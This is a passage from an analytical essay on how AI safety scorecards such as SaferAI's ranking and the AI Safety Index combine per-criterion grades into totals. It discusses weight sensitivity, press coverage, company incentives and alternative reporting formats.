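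The same happens with effectiveness and adherence. Suppose both are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across many frameworks and are unrelated, and a framework's real value is their product. Their plain average then has a correlation of 0.93 with that product. But a framework with 0 for effectiveness and 1 for adherence has an average of 0.5, which puts it above half of the others, although it has no chance of working.

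Both facts can be true because a correlation measures how well a rule performs across all cases. Framework X is unusual because it has failing grades on credibility and robustness, so the rule can be wrong about it and still have an excellent correlation. An admissions office can tolerate a few such errors, but a safety scorecard covers only a dozen companies, and one badly overrated framework could matter more than ranking the rest correctly.

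### A ranking that barely moved

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the view that weights matter little. It tested nine AI models on 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in Excel. Bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, sorted them into six categories and weighted them from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). Tripling a category's weight moved no AI model by more than one place in the ranking.

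SaferAI's ranking is less stable under the same test. Tripling the weight of one of its four dimensions raises that dimension's share of the total from 25% to 50%. Microsoft falls from sixth to ninth when risk identification gets the extra weight, and Google DeepMind falls from fifth to eighth when governance does. In all four cases, at least one company moves two places or more, and in two of them OpenAI replaces Anthropic at the top.

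One reason for the difference is that the banking test has about 15,000 criteria in total, while SaferAI has 65 per company. The models' overall scores also ranged from 29% to 58%, with some wide gaps between adjacent models, and repeated runs always produced the same order. In SaferAI's ranking, many companies in the middle are only a point or two apart.

Lau and colleagues could also check their scores against an outside judgment, which nobody can do for safety frameworks. Bankers rated a sample of the models' work, and work that scored at least 80% was 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable as work that scored less.

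A stable ranking can still hide failures. GPT-5.4 came first with about 58%, but it met every critical criterion on only 2% of the tasks. The bankers rated none of the work they reviewed as ready to send without changes.

### Grades without a total

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* recommends publishing a separate grade for each criterion. Separate grades show a company what to improve, and they need no weights. Readers can also see when one framework does at least as well as another on every criterion and better on at least one.

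If a scorecard publishes no total, readers may average the grades themselves, as Alaga and colleagues foresaw. Dawes raises another concern, that people are good at choosing relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and gave an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

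This suggests that a published formula could be better than leaving the total to each reader's intuition. It also casts some doubt on the single letter grades that the AI Safety Index's reviewers give whole domains. But the biopsy study had a clear outcome and 193 cases, so it is only indirect evidence about safety grades.

Stein-Perlman introduced the AI Lab Watch scorecard with the remark "I don't feel great about the numbers", and a reader asked why the site had so many of them. The reply was that they were "much better than nothing", conveyed real information, and would be hard to make less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that numbers help readers find the interesting parts of a large amount of text, such as categories where companies differ widely or score very low.

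Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and suggested dropping the percentages because they were based on guesswork. The designer's defense partly answers this complaint, because numbers can help readers find the right place without being precise. But the defense applies only to category scores, since an overall score doesn't help readers find anything within a company's record.

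### What the press reports

Some coverage of the AI Safety Index in July 2026 began with the overall ranking. AFP's headline was about the whole industry, but the article's summary mentioned Anthropic's first place before the industry's failures. The index gave Anthropic a C+, but *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opened by calling it the world's safest AI company according to independent experts.

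Krishan contrasted the ranking with the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. The use of a total partly explains the contrast, because a company can rank first overall despite a serious concern about one subject. Anthropic's grade for current harms, the domain that covers military use, even rose in that edition.

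Other reports ignored the ranking. Here &amp; Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) led with companies backing away from safety protocols, as did Axios. A few articles can't show what the press usually does, but these suggest that a clear finding about the whole industry can make the headline instead of a ranking.

Removing the total might not remove the ranking. Krishan also reported that Anthropic led five of the six domains. Counting first places is itself a scoring rule that gives each domain equal weight, regardless of the size of the lead. Journalists could count first places in any profile of domain scores.

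### Incentives

Alaga and colleagues hope companies will compete to be "best in class", especially if the grades are public and people consider them legitimate. A total makes that competition easy to follow, but it also gives companies a number to optimize.

Companies can use published weights to see which points are easiest to earn. On SaferAI's scorecard, involving external auditors is worth up to 2.5 points, while showing that deployment safeguards are sufficient is worth only 1.8 and is probably much harder. A company that wants a better score will start by involving external auditors.

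If each weight in a scorecard reflected how much its criterion reduces risk, a company that pursued the easiest points would also be making the easiest improvements in safety. But a company can sometimes earn points without improving safety, for example by choosing undemanding auditors. Changing the weights wouldn't solve this problem, because the fault is in how the scorecard measures the criterion.

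Hidden weights, such as those that the AI Safety Index's reviewers use within each domain, make such calculations harder. But a company that suspects the reviewers were unfair, or a reader who suspects they were too generous, can't check. This makes it harder to establish the grades' legitimacy, which is supposed to motivate companies.

A publisher could instead disclose the weights and keep some of the tests secret. Lau and colleagues published 100 tasks and how they score them, but held back others to detect models that do well only on the public ones. Graders of safety frameworks could announce all criteria and weights in advance, then choose one threat model per company at random and examine the evidence for it in depth. A company would have to prepare good evidence for every threat model, because it wouldn't know which one they would choose.

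Optimizing for known criteria can also produce real gains. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of their tasks and tested them on the remaining 20. One model's score on those 20 rose from 1% to as much as 13%, and the other's rose from 3% to as much as 14%. The researchers found no evidence that the models had learned to exploit the grading.

### Four ways to report the results

A publisher can choose a format between a bare ranking and a bare list of grades. The table shows SaferAI's scores for the two companies it rates highest in four such formats.

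| Format | What readers would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | Anthropic: 26, 21, 41 and 49. OpenAI: 32, 28, 38 and 35. | Readers do their own averaging |
| Total with a floor of 25% on each dimension | OpenAI has 33% and clears the floor. Anthropic has 34% but falls short on risk analysis and evaluation. | Results depend on where the floor is |
| Total with a rank interval | Both companies rank first or second. | A high rank can still mean a poor framework |
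| Weights the reader can adjust | Anthropic leads if governance has more than about 19% of the weight. | Many readers may keep the default weights |

A profile suits companies and regulators, who need to know what is wrong with a framework and have time to read the details. Sorting the companies from best to worst would bring back a ranking, so the publisher could list them alphabetically instead. It could also put credibility and robustness at the top, so that a reader who stops early still sees the grades for whether the framework would work.

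The floor gives casual readers the most important warning in a form short enough for a headline. On SaferAI's scale, a score of 25% means that a framework partially addresses a criterion. That is a modest demand, but only OpenAI, of the twelve companies, meets it on all four dimensions. If the floor were 20%, Anthropic would pass too. The publisher should therefore set the floor before seeing the scores, because otherwise it would in effect be choosing which companies pass.

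Rank intervals discourage readers from making too much of small differences. In the seven versions of SaferAI's ranking discussed earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI were always the top two, so "first or second" is a fairer description of either than a single rank. But an interval only compares companies, so it would be the same if every framework were twice as good or half as good. It should be published with an absolute measure, such as the floor.

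Adjustable weights let readers apply their own priorities and see whether the result changes. A user who moved governance from 25% to 15% would see OpenAI overtake Anthropic, and would learn more about how much that lead depends on the weights than from a paragraph of caveats. The publisher still has to choose the default weights, and the press will probably report the scores they produce.

Companies could also advertise whichever weights make them look best. On SaferAI's scores, for example, xAI could rise from eighth place to sixth by giving risk identification half the weight. Changing the weights would not correct errors in the grades, and readers who choose their own weights may trust the resulting ranking more than the grades justify.
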